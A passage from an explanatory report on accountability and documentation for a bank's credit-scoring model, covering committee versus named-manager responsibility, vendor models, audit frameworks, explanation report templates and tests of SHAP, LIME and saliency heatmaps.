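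The committee also needs a policy on models that go into use before validation is complete. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may justify this, with limits on use or closer monitoring. The PRA expects such exceptions to be temporary and to have senior management's support. Exceptions with no end date tend to become permanent, so the mandate should make them expire automatically. The mandate should also make it easier to stop a model than to restart it. For example, the chair alone could suspend the loan model on discovering that refusal letters give false reasons, but only the full committee could put it back into use.

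### A committee or a named person?

British law makes senior bank managers personally accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, regulators approve each senior manager, and the bank sets out in a Statement of Responsibilities what that person answers for. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in that area, the regulators can fine the manager personally, provided they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively. The PRA expects at least one senior manager's statement to include model risk.

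The case for naming a person comes largely from the 2008 financial crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to group decisions. Someone who may be fined has a strong reason to ask how the developer tested the explanation. In 2023, the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over a failed IT migration that locked customers out of their accounts. He had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance from its supplier. The case did not involve AI, but an executive who accepts a vendor's letter as proof that a credit model's explanations are sound takes a similar risk.

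A committee may be better placed to judge the loan model, because no executive is likely to know enough about statistics, lending and discrimination law to do it alone. A committee can also hear objections that would never reach the executive. Personal liability may lead an executive to refuse a useful model, or to collect reassuring paperwork instead of running good tests. Addleshaw Goddard also observes that one of the first problems in applying the regime to AI is identifying the responsible senior manager, because many people may be involved.

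The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms carried out with the FCA, found that 84% of the firms using AI had one or more people accountable for their AI framework. When asked who was accountable for particular uses and their outputs, 72% of firms using or planning to use AI named executive leadership, 64% named developers and data science teams, and 57% named business users. Most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies, which could reflect a careful division of work or could mean that nobody knows who would have to answer the regulator's questions. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests checking whether a firm can explain who oversees its models from day to day and who has ultimate accountability.

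The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) superseded the 2024 survey in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, up from 75% two years earlier, but warns that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Most of the detailed findings rest on 105 firms that completed the full survey.

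A bank can use both kinds of responsibility. The committee can decide on the loan model while the executive answers for whether the committee has the people, time and evidence to decide well. The mandate should also cover disagreements between them. A sensible rule would let the executive impose stricter limits at any time, but require the executive to give written reasons and report to the board before overriding a refusal by the committee.

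### When the model comes from a vendor

Accountability is harder to assign when the bank buys the model. In the 2024 survey, the Bank of England found that 46% of firms using or planning to use AI had only a "partial understanding" of the technologies they used, while 34% claimed a complete one. It attributed the gap largely to third-party models. Dependence on suppliers has since grown. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026 and 53% of those they rated highly material.

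Under the EU's AI Act, the vendor, as provider, will answer for the technical file and the instructions for use. The bank, as deployer, will answer for following those instructions, and under Article 26 it must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The vendor would answer for instructions that present an unreliable explanation tool as accurate, but if it had warned that the tool was unreliable, the bank would answer for copying the tool's reasons into refusal letters anyway.

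British financial supervisors hold a bank responsible for a vendor's model as well as for how the bank uses it. The PRA holds the board and senior management ultimately responsible for model risk even when they outsource. A bank should make sure that the vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data are relevant to its customers, and monitor the results using its own outcomes. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA also holds that firms cannot outsource responsibility to technology vendors or algorithms.

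The vendor may still refuse to explain how the model works or what data it learned from. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that supervisors disagree about what should happen in that case. Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that validators may have to work with the best information available. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

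The Emirati rule gives a buyer a strong argument in negotiations, but few banks could claim to fully understand any large neural network, even one they built. The Japanese approach is more practical, but the best information available may be very little if the bank never asked for more. A bank that takes this approach can still be strict about what it claims. Its validator can run the debt test through the vendor's ordinary interface. That test supports a claim about whether debt affects the scores, but not about how the network combines debt with income. The owner should record what the vendor withheld and which claims the bank has dropped as a result, and the committee can then restrict or refuse the model.

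The bank has the most influence before it signs the contract. Lewis Silkin lists audit rights, transparency about training data and model behaviour, and the handling of model updates among the terms that now receive more attention in negotiations. Update terms are easy to overlook, but if the vendor replaces the model without notice, the bank's explanation tests may no longer apply to the model it is using.

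### Internal and external audits

Outside banking, a company may have no validators. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed an internal audit framework that technology companies could use before releasing an AI system. The auditors are employees from outside the product team who examine the system during its development. Their role is closer to that of a bank's validators than to that of its internal audit department, which mostly checks whether other people's controls work.

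The framework has five stages. Auditors begin with scoping, in which they review the intended use and the harm it could cause. They then map the people and teams involved, collect the documents the developers should have produced, and test the system. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on a plan to reduce the remaining risks. For the loan model, mapping would establish who chose SHAP and the reference group. If the developer had no record of those choices, the auditors would discover the gap while collecting documents, before anyone relied on the explanation.

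Raji and colleagues illustrated the framework with hypothetical companies, so they argue for a procedure but give no evidence that audited systems do less harm. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. An auditor who delays a profitable product may struggle to stay objective, even with a separate reporting line.

An external auditor is one response to that problem. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control'*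 (NDTV Profit, 2026).

Public companies already use this arrangement for their accounts, but financial auditors work to detailed accounting standards, and no comparable standard exists for explanations of AI models. An outside auditor could check whether a developer followed its own controls and whether the board committee received the results. The auditor would have to choose and defend a test before concluding that an explanation was right. The accord also places no duty on a bank that builds its loan process on one of these companies' models, so the bank's own executive would still have to answer for the contents of the refusal letters.

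## What should the report contain?

Before the committee approves the loan model, it needs to know what the bank claims about why the model makes its decisions, how staff tested each claim and which tests failed. No widely used template collects all of this. Researchers have designed forms that describe an explanation method in general, and public bodies have designed others for a model and its use. A bank can combine the two, but it has to add a field for each claim about the model's decisions.

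### What the published templates cover

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes a standard sheet for every explanation method, with 36 items drawn from a survey of the research literature and grouped under five headings. The functional items describe what a method can explain and for which kinds of model. The operational items describe how people interact with the method, and the usability items describe what makes an explanation helpful to its recipient. The safety items include information leaks and the stability of explanations, and the validation items are user studies and artificial experiments.

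One functional item covers caveats, such as how correlated inputs affect an explanation's quality. That warning would have helped the bank's developer, because applicants with low incomes also tended to have heavy debts. Sokol and Flach completed a sheet for LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to artificial cases similar to the original case. Other researchers had already found LIME's explanations unstable, and Sokol and Flach argue that a list like theirs could have prevented some of the method's problems. Their evidence is the LIME sheet, which they wrote after those problems were known.

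*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) uses ten attributes to describe feature attribution methods, including SHAP and the methods behind many heatmaps. Five concern how a method works, such as whether it gives the same result when run twice and how heavily it depends on the user's settings. Three concern how the explanation responds to changes in the input, the target label or the model, and two concern how people perceive the result.

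The report should list the explanation method's settings. For example, a method called integrated gradients compares the input with a blank one, and software often uses a black image as the blank. But black pixels in an X-ray can carry information, such as the position of a fracture, and with this default the method would mark them as unimportant. If the report lists "baseline: black image" among the settings, a radiologist can spot the problem without reading any code.

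The six-section template from Ramachandram and colleagues comes closest to a full report. Its twelve elements include the method and its limitations, measures of fidelity and stability, the results of user studies, and the risk that explanations mislead people. They also ask for negative results in their advice on evaluation. But they don't ask for a named owner or approver, and their worked example omits one of the six sections, stakeholder assessment.

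*Documentation*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists what an organisation could record at each stage from the decision to use AI to the delivery of explanations. The list includes the alternatives the organisation rejected and the people responsible. For a model that nobody can follow directly, it also includes an outline of the local and global explanation techniques, which may be in the form of detailed specifications. The ICO suggests that staff see the limitations and uncertainty of these tools, but it does not explicitly ask for tests of whether the explanations are faithful. The list cites the old rules on automated decisions, which Parliament rewrote in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so a British bank should look for updated guidance on the legal requirements.

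The *AI Model Card* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) is a much shorter form that developers attach to a model's entry in an AI registry. Its subtitle is "AI Explainability Template".

### How a complete form can miss the error

Suppose the bank uses Virginia's form for its loan model. The form has one box for global explanation, "Feature Importance Scores", and one for local explanation, "Feature Contribution Scores". The bank could enter "debt minus 20, income minus 10" in the second box. The form has no box for the method, software, settings or reference group, or for any test of the scores, so a reviewer would have no reason to suspect that the debt figure made no difference to this applicant's score. It is also unclear what to enter in the second box, because developers complete the form once per model and every applicant has different contribution scores.

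Virginia ODGA handles responsibility better than the researchers do. Its form has fields for the owner, creator, approver, current version and next scheduled review, and the office requires an update every quarter or after any material change.

| Field | Sokol and Flach | Boggust and colleagues | Ramachandram and colleagues | ICO | Virginia ODGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
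| Decision and audience | For the method in general | For the method in general | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation method and settings | Mostly the method | Yes | Yes | Outline or full specification | No |
| Claim in one testable sentence | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tests of the explanation | For the method in general | For the method in general | Yes, including negative results | Not explicitly | No |
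| Known limits of the explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limits of the model only |
| Material for repeating the work | Partly | Links to papers and code | Yes | Partly | Link to a repository |
| Owner, approver, expiry | No | No | Update procedures only | Responsible people | Owner, approver and next review |

The row for the claim is empty because all five templates describe a method, a model or a process. The ICO suggests one way to fill it, the assurance case, which is a structured argument that starts from a claim about a system and sets out the evidence for it. The ICO has in mind broad properties such as safety or fairness, but a bank can use an assurance case for a much narrower claim about debt.

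### The fields, and the errors they expose

The report should begin with the model's name, its version, and the date it was last trained. If a bank tests an explanation in January and retrains the model in February, the explanation may no longer describe the model. Readers can catch an outdated explanation before checking anything else by comparing the version in the report with the one now scoring applications.

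The report then states which decision the scores support, which here is whether to grant a personal loan, with a cut-off of 50. Readers can then tell if the scores are reused for another purpose. If the bank later uses them to set interest rates, its tests of the reasons for refusal will not show why one borrower pays more than another.

The report should state the question and its audience in one field. "Why did this applicant score 30?" calls for a local explanation, while "What does the model weigh most heavily?" calls for a global one. A reader can then check whether staff have answered one kind of question with evidence for the other, or sent a loan officer an answer written for validators.

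For the explanation method, the developer should give its name, the software release and every setting that could change the result. With SHAP, these include the reference group and any random seed (the number that makes a random procedure repeatable). The developer also has to choose what SHAP substitutes for an input it leaves out of a calculation. Some versions use values from similar applicants, which can attribute to debt an effect that comes from income. This field lets a validator find results that depend on a default nobody considered.

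The developer should also explain why they chose the method. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, eight of whom had used attribution methods, and all eight had chosen methods for their popularity in earlier work. A popular method may still be wrong for the bank's data.

The claim should be one sentence that a test could prove wrong, such as "Halving this applicant's debt, with nothing else changed, would raise the score by at least ten points." This takes a minute to test, whereas "Debt is an important factor" is too vague to test at all. Fixing the sentence also makes it easier to notice when people strengthen the wording as it passes between departments. The developer may write that SHAP gave debt the largest value, which is all the developer observed, but the committee paper may call debt the main factor, and the letter may tell the applicant that the bank refused the loan because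 of debt.

The report should present evidence for and against the claim side by side, with the number of cases and the size of the effect. The usual error is to count the same evidence twice. For example, five SHAP runs that use the same settings and produce the same ranking are one piece of evidence.

The report should have a separate field for failed tests because people tend to leave them out. This field should also list the other specifications the developer tried. If the developer tried twenty specifications and debt ranked first in three, a reader who sees only those three will be far too confident. Staff should never leave the field blank, since a blank could mean either that every test succeeded or that nobody ran any.

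Another field lists the cases where the claim does not hold. Sokol and Flach suggest a simple measure, the share of all cases to which an explanation applies. For example, the field would show that a claim is true of salaried applicants but false of self-employed ones, which an average over both groups would hide.

The data field identifies the test cases, the period they come from and how the analyst chose them. This lets a reader tell whether the bank tested its explanation on customers unlike those it serves now, or only on easy cases.

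Another analyst should be able to repeat the work without the developer's help, which requires the saved model, logged inputs, code and settings. Ramachandram and colleagues also recommend using several random seeds where results depend partly on chance. If the bank has already deleted the inputs, as the EU's six-month minimum for logs may allow, this field will show that nobody can check the explanation of that decision any more.

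The last field lists the owner, the reviewer, the approval and its expiry date. It shows which claims nobody has reviewed or nobody now answers for. An expiry date is stricter than Virginia's review date because, once it passes, the bank has to stop using the claim until someone renews the approval.

### One completed record

Here is how the bank might fill in these fields for the claim that debt was the main reason for this refusal. The dates and version number are invented.

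| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Consumer loan network, version 4.2, last trained on 8 January |
| Decision supported | Refusal of one personal loan; score 30, cut-off 50 |
| Question and audience | Why did this applicant score 30, when the reference group averages 60? For the validator and the committee |
| Method, software and settings | SHAP; software release and random seed in the attached settings file; reference group of past applicants; omitted inputs replaced with values from similar applicants |
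| Claim | "Debt was the main reason for this refusal." Test: lowering debt to the reference group's average, with nothing else changed, raises the score by more than the same change to any other input |
| Evidence for | SHAP assigns minus 20 to debt and minus 10 to income |
| Evidence against | With debt at the group's average, the score is still 30 |
| Tests failed | The test above. In a wider test on 200 old applications, 183 scores did not move when debt fell |
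| Cases where the claim does not hold | This applicant. The other 17 old applications need further study |
| Data used | The logged application and 200 old applications chosen by the validator |
| Needed to repeat the work | Saved model, logged inputs, settings file and test code, all in the model repository |
| Owner, reviewer, approval and expiry | Owner: head of consumer lending. Reviewer: the validator. Committee rejected the claim on 20 January. Corrected explanation due by 1 March |

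The failed test doesn't prove that income caused the refusal. The validator would have to change the income figure as well, and perhaps income and debt together, before the bank could give income as the reason. SHAP may also have worked as designed. Here it replaced omitted inputs with values from similar applicants, so its score for debt partly measured what a person's debt indicates about their income. The developer took that score as a measure of how the model used debt.

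A bank that refuses thousands of applicants a month can't complete this table by hand for each of them. It can complete one record for each kind of claim it wants to make, and have the system log the model version, inputs, settings and explanation for every decision. If an applicant complains, an analyst can use the log to produce a record for that decision.

### Different versions for different readers

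*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies, and describes a trade-off between one document for everybody and a separate one for each audience. A single document is easier to maintain, but non-technical readers often struggle with it. In one of the reviewed studies, many non-technical practitioners could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. Separate documents suit their readers better, but staff may lose track of which one is authoritative.

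The bank can avoid most of the confusion by keeping one full technical file and extracting every other version from it. Each extract should carry the same claim, word for word, and the same version number. The validator and auditors use the full file, which holds the completed records, the code and all the test results.

The committee needs about two pages covering the claim, the strongest evidence against it, the failed tests and the decision it has to make. The owner will be tempted to shorten this version by cutting the failed tests, which the committee needs most. The regulator's version can contain nearly everything, arranged by legal requirement so that an official can find the entry for each one. A public version could cover the model's purpose, the kinds of reasons the bank gives, how it tested them and where they are unreliable.

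A bank has good reasons to withhold some material. Sokol and Flach point out that a counterfactual explanation can reveal a model's exact thresholds, and that explanations of some models expose individual records from the training data. Explanations can also show people how to cheat the model. The bank can sometimes reduce these risks without deleting anything, for example by giving a range or a general direction of change.

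When the bank deletes something, it should leave a note in the same place saying what kind of information was removed, why, who made the decision and who can still see the original. In the public version of the debt record, the note might read: "Removed: the 200 test applications. Reason: personal data. Decided by: data protection officer. Available to: auditors and the regulator." "Commercially sensitive" is too vague a reason for removing a whole page. If the bank removes a failed test, it must also remove the claim that failed it.

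### Do people complete and use these documents?

Most of the large studies are of model cards, because developers publish them. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, in October 2022. About 43% had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. Among the hundred most downloaded models, the figures were 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation. The researchers searched for keywords, so they could tell whether a section existed but not whether it was accurate.

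They also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. For 16 of the models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%, while comparable models showed no significant change. The other 26 showed no clear benefit, possibly because the period included American Thanksgiving. Downloads are a weak measure of use, since nobody knows whether the people who downloaded the models read or understood the cards.

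Those cards date from before ChatGPT, but newer studies find similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80% didn't mention interpretability. Developers used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage, which makes the cards hard to compare. The sample is small, but the shortfall is too large to blame on a few careless developers.

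In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to build standard inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every inventory had all the required fields, but these cover little more than the basic structure needed to identify a model. Limitations and meaningful descriptions were mostly weak or missing. Like Liang and colleagues, *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that popular models tend to have more complete documentation.

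A complete model card can also be inaccurate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a gap between the performance providers claimed and what models achieved in independent use.

A bank's internal files may well be better than the documentation on a public model site, where many people who upload models have no supervisor to satisfy. But the studies of working practice that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed give reason to doubt this. Organisations rarely made documentation a priority unless a regulation or client required it. Staff in a hurry copied text from documents about other systems or left questions unanswered, and those who wrote records afterwards had forgotten important details.

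Evidence that documentation improves decisions is limited. In one study, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted, but still struggled to say what to do about them. Winecoff and Bogen conclude that research offers "mixed support" for the ways documentation is supposed to help.

### The objection that templates encourage box-ticking

A critic could say that a longer form would only give the bank more boxes to fill with empty phrases, and there is some evidence for this. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) found that some published cards were copies of existing ones with minimal changes. Language models have made filling in forms even easier. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports that a generated card has considerably more empty sections when the language model cannot use the research paper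 behind the AI model. Leaving a section empty is at least honest, but a bank's staff could easily ask the language model to fill every box with fluent text.

Sokol and Flach defend the checklist by comparing it to the ones surgeons use to account for their instruments after an operation. Experienced people make simple mistakes under pressure, and a list catches many of them. The comparison works better for checklist fields that a validator can confirm as easily as a nurse counts instruments, such as a version number or a random seed. It works less well for "Is the explanation reliable?", which a tired developer will answer "yes" because there is no similarly easy way to check.

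The bank should therefore prefer fields that require a number, a file, a name or a test result. Developers should fill them in as they work, while they still remember which settings they tried. The validator can then choose a few entries at random and repeat them. Winecoff and Bogen recommend regularly checking documentation against specific success criteria. Two suitable criteria for this bank would be whether another analyst can reproduce a result within a day and whether any report in the past year led the committee to change a decision.

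Even a good form takes time to fill in, and the bank may have hundreds of models. The ICO accepts that a system recommending groceries or films needs less detail than one used in recruitment. For a minor model, the bank could record only the version, the claim, the failed tests and the owner. It couldn't repeat the work in full from that record, but a reader could still see whether any test contradicted the claim and whom to ask about it.

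## How is a feature-based explanation tested?

In the bank's record of the debt claim, a SHAP result conflicts with a failed test. To weigh them, the committee needs to know how SHAP calculates the minus 20 for debt and what the validator's test and similar tests can establish.

### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score in the reference group. The software reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time and notes how far the average score moves with each. An input's attribution is its average movement over all possible orders. In symbols, the attribution of input j in a model with n inputs is

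φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs without j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The second bracket is the change in the average score when j is added to S, where v(S) is the average score given only the inputs in S.

The calculation is short if the loan model has only two inputs:

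| Known inputs | Average score, compared with all applicants | Average score, compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 |
| Debt only | 45 | 64 |
| Income only | 55 | 56 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |
| **Attribution to debt** | **−20** | **−21** |
| **Attribution to income** | **−10** | **−29** |

When the comparison is with all applicants, debt lowers the average by 15 points if it is counted first (from 60 to 45) and by 25 if it is counted second (from 55 to 30). Its attribution is the mean of these changes, minus 20. Income lowers the average by 5 or 15, so its attribution is minus 10. The two attributions add up to the gap of 30, as Shapley attributions always do. When the comparison is with approved applicants, the gap is 50. Debt then lowers the average by 16 or 26 and income by 24 or 34, so their attributions are minus 21 and minus 29.

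The main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to income, although the model and the applicant are the same. Neither answer is wrong. Comparing the applicant with all applicants shows how they differ from the typical applicant, while comparing them with approved applicants shows how they differ from people who got the loan. For a refusal letter, approved applicants seem like the better choice. The report must name the comparison group and justify it, and the developer should choose the group before seeing any attributions. Otherwise, a bank that doesn't want to discuss income could pick the comparison that ranks debt first.

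How the software fills in missing inputs matters just as much. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual methods. The observational method averages over people who share the known values. The interventional method keeps the known values fixed and draws the others from the whole reference group, even if no real person has the resulting combination.

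The bank used the observational version, which takes values from similar applicants. Suppose its model ignores debt and scores people on income alone. Everyone with this applicant's income scores 30. People with this much debt score 20 on average, because most of them earn less than this applicant. Debt then lowers the average score by 40 if it comes first (from 60 to 20) and by nothing if it comes second, which averages to minus 20. Income lowers the average score by 30 if it comes first and raises it by 10 if it comes second, which averages to minus 10. These attributions match the table, even though the model ignores debt. The interventional version would have given debt zero and income minus 30, which fits the validator's finding that lowering the debt left the score at 30.

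The interventional version is therefore safer for a claim about how the model works. But it runs the model on unrealistic cases, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job, where the output may mean little.

Forty inputs can be combined into more than a trillion sets, so the software usually samples some of them. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used 1,500 samples and 40 reference cases for a model with twelve inputs. Because of the sampling, two runs with different random seeds give slightly different attributions for the same applicant.

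### LIME and heatmaps

LIME fits a linear formula to its artificial cases, giving more weight to those closest to the real applicant. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Each one describes how steeply the score changes near this applicant, so it isn't directly comparable to a SHAP attribution, which is a share of the gap in score between the applicant and the reference group.

The formula may fit the model badly. LIME's measure of fit, R², is 1 when the formula perfectly reproduces the model's scores around the applicant. In Patel's experiment the median R² was 0.545, and one explanation in five fell below 0.5. A bank that uses LIME should record R² and the number of inputs in the formula for every explanation. The analyst has to choose the number of inputs in advance (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026).

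Many heatmaps start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others use the network's internal feature maps, which record where in the image the network detected particular patterns. Both need access to the network's internals, which a vendor may refuse to give.

### Changing the inputs

The most direct test is to change an input that supposedly matters and see how the output responds. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In single deletion, the analyst removes or alters one input at a time, and the input with the largest attribution should cause the largest change in the output. In incremental deletion, the analyst removes inputs cumulatively, in order of importance or in reverse, and checks whether the output changes as expected from the ranking.

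The validator's debt test, a single deletion, is strong evidence against the bank's claim because it checks exactly what the claim predicts, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignores debt. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has heavy debt or a low income, and this applicant has both. Lowering the debt alone doesn't change the decision, and neither does raising the income alone, even though the model uses both. The validator would have to change them together to detect this. Forty inputs make 780 pairs, so the validator will need to choose which pairs to test.

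The replacement value also affects the result. A score might stay at 30 when debt falls to the group's average but rise when it falls to zero. Analysts often black out a region of an image, which produces a picture unlike anything in the training data. If the output changes, the black patch itself may be the cause.

Even so, changing the inputs answers some questions that attributions cannot. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are "complete" and "linear". Complete means that the attributions add up to the gap between the model's output and the reference average. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution its effect would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For moderately complex models, including ordinary neural networks, the paper proves that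 a user of such a method has no general guarantee of beating random guesses about how the model would respond to a change in an input.

The proof depends on pairs of models that have the same attributions but respond in completely different ways when inputs change. The two loan models above are a small example. A negative attribution to income does not show that a higher income would raise the score, and a zero attribution does not show that the model ignores an input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial study that made the second inference by treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

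The theorem is about guarantees, so SHAP may still be right about a particular model. But Bilodeau and colleagues found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times to answer it. The bank can still use SHAP to decide which of the forty inputs to test first.

### Randomising the model

A heatmap should change if the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, until no learned weights remained. Separately, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network to memorise the wrong labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct ones.

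Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method based on a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Their heatmaps barely changed as the researchers destroyed the network, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. A radiologist could find such an outline persuasive even though it gives no information about how the network reached its diagnosis.

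Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. After randomisation, an observer could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the heatmap. But the signs of the pixels' scores were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the prediction might now count against it, and the correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell to about zero. Adebayo and colleagues therefore warn against judging heatmaps by eye. A report should compare the heatmaps numerically and say whether the comparison ignores the signs, because that can change whether the method passes the test.

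A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that sanity-check results depend on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passed on specially designed tasks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how the analyst randomises the weights. A failure is therefore good reason to reject a heatmap method for the task on which it failed, but not for every task.

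Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. SHAP and LIME would almost always pass, because they work from the model's outputs, and randomizing the weights changes those outputs. The test is most useful for heatmaps and adds little to the bank's evidence about debt.

### Repeating the explanation

The easiest stability test is to rerun the same explanation with another random seed. Patel did this for a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Age's share of all attributions varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between SHAP runs. The rankings of the inputs were almost identical between SHAP runs (a correlation of 0.997) and slightly less consistent between LIME runs (0.944).

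Patel then grouped ages into bands, a routine step in preparing data, without retraining the model. Depending on the bands, this changed the model's decision for 0.8% to 5.8% of people. For another 45% to 94%, the decision stayed the same but SHAP's figure for age changed by more than repeated runs could plausibly explain. The three most important inputs typically didn't change. With LIME, the effect exceeded the usual difference between two runs in only two of six conditions. Without that comparison, a researcher might have reported all six as real effects.

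The model was now receiving a rounded age and SHAP explained its response to that, so the SHAP results are not errors. They still suggest that a bank can trust a shortlist of reasons more than exact figures, such as an insurer's statement that driving history accounts for 40% of a premium. The evidence comes from one model, one dataset and 120 people, so a bank should repeat the exercise on its own data, which takes little more than computing time.

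If one more euro of income changes the explanation completely, the explanation method may be unstable, or the model's score may change sharply at that point. In the second case, a faithful explanation would change sharply too. The analyst should therefore record the change in the score alongside the change in the explanation.

A harsher test is to retrain the model with a different random seed and check whether the ranking of inputs changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that the ranking was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Correlated inputs cause the instability. For example, income and debt-to-income ratio are closely related in lending data, and the paper reports that over 20 retrainings SHAP can rank income first about half the time and debt-to-income ratio first the other half.

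Their proof is that if two equally good models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, any ranking that stays the same for both must misdescribe one of them. They propose averaging SHAP results over 25 or more models and reporting a tie where the order is unclear. That average describes what the bank's training procedure tends to produce, rather than the particular model that refused the applicant. A tie is also of limited help to someone who wants to know what to change.

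Caraker and colleagues are independent researchers. A computer has checked their proof but not the survey of datasets. Their rankings are global, so they do not directly explain the decision on one applicant. Still, a bank can train five models, the minimum for their main diagnostic test, and see whether debt and income swap places in the rankings. If they do, the bank has reason to doubt any general statement that one matters more than the other.

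### Comparing methods and using known reasons

Analysts often run a second explanation method to check the first. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds that practitioners then have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust.

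Two methods can rank features differently and both be right. SHAP may rank debt first because the applicant's debt is far above the group's average, while LIME ranks income first because the score is most sensitive to income near this applicant's values. The analyst should check whether the methods measure the same thing before treating a conflict as an error.

Agreement between two explanation methods is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share a flaw. It is even weaker if the developer trained the model to make the methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes to reduce conflicts. The bank should ask whether its developers trained the model this way, and should never settle a conflict by keeping the explanation that the loan officers prefer.

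A better way to compare methods is to try them on a model whose decision rules the analyst already knows. Lago and colleagues call this a white box check and suggest using a transparent model, such as a decision tree. The bank could build a tree that refuses people on income alone, run it on real applications and see whether SHAP gives any weight to debt. With the observational setting it would, and the developer would learn about the problem before writing any refusal letters.

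For images, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used pictures that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. A correct heatmap should highlight the object that determines the network's answer, and the heatmaps from the methods tested generally did. There is little reason to trust a method on hard cases if it fails this easy one, but a method that passes may still fail on a large network, where the reasons for an answer can be far more complicated.

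### The FDA researchers' framework

Lago and three colleagues at the FDA combined several of these tests into a framework for medical devices. Its four criteria are consistency (their word for stability), plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and usefulness. An explanation is useful if it helps a clinician do the task better or faster.

The results go on a card with two parts. The descriptive part covers the method, its software, the intended users and task, known limitations and failures, and how the developer validated it. The quantitative part reports the measurements for the criteria. The framework is meant to start a discussion and is not an FDA requirement.

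The researchers tried it on two heatmap methods. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on the prediction. Eigen CAM picks out the dominant patterns in the network's feature maps. The test images were synthetic, so the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. There were 150 mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. The researchers trained the detection model on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and tested it on lesions of 5 mm to make its performance more variable.

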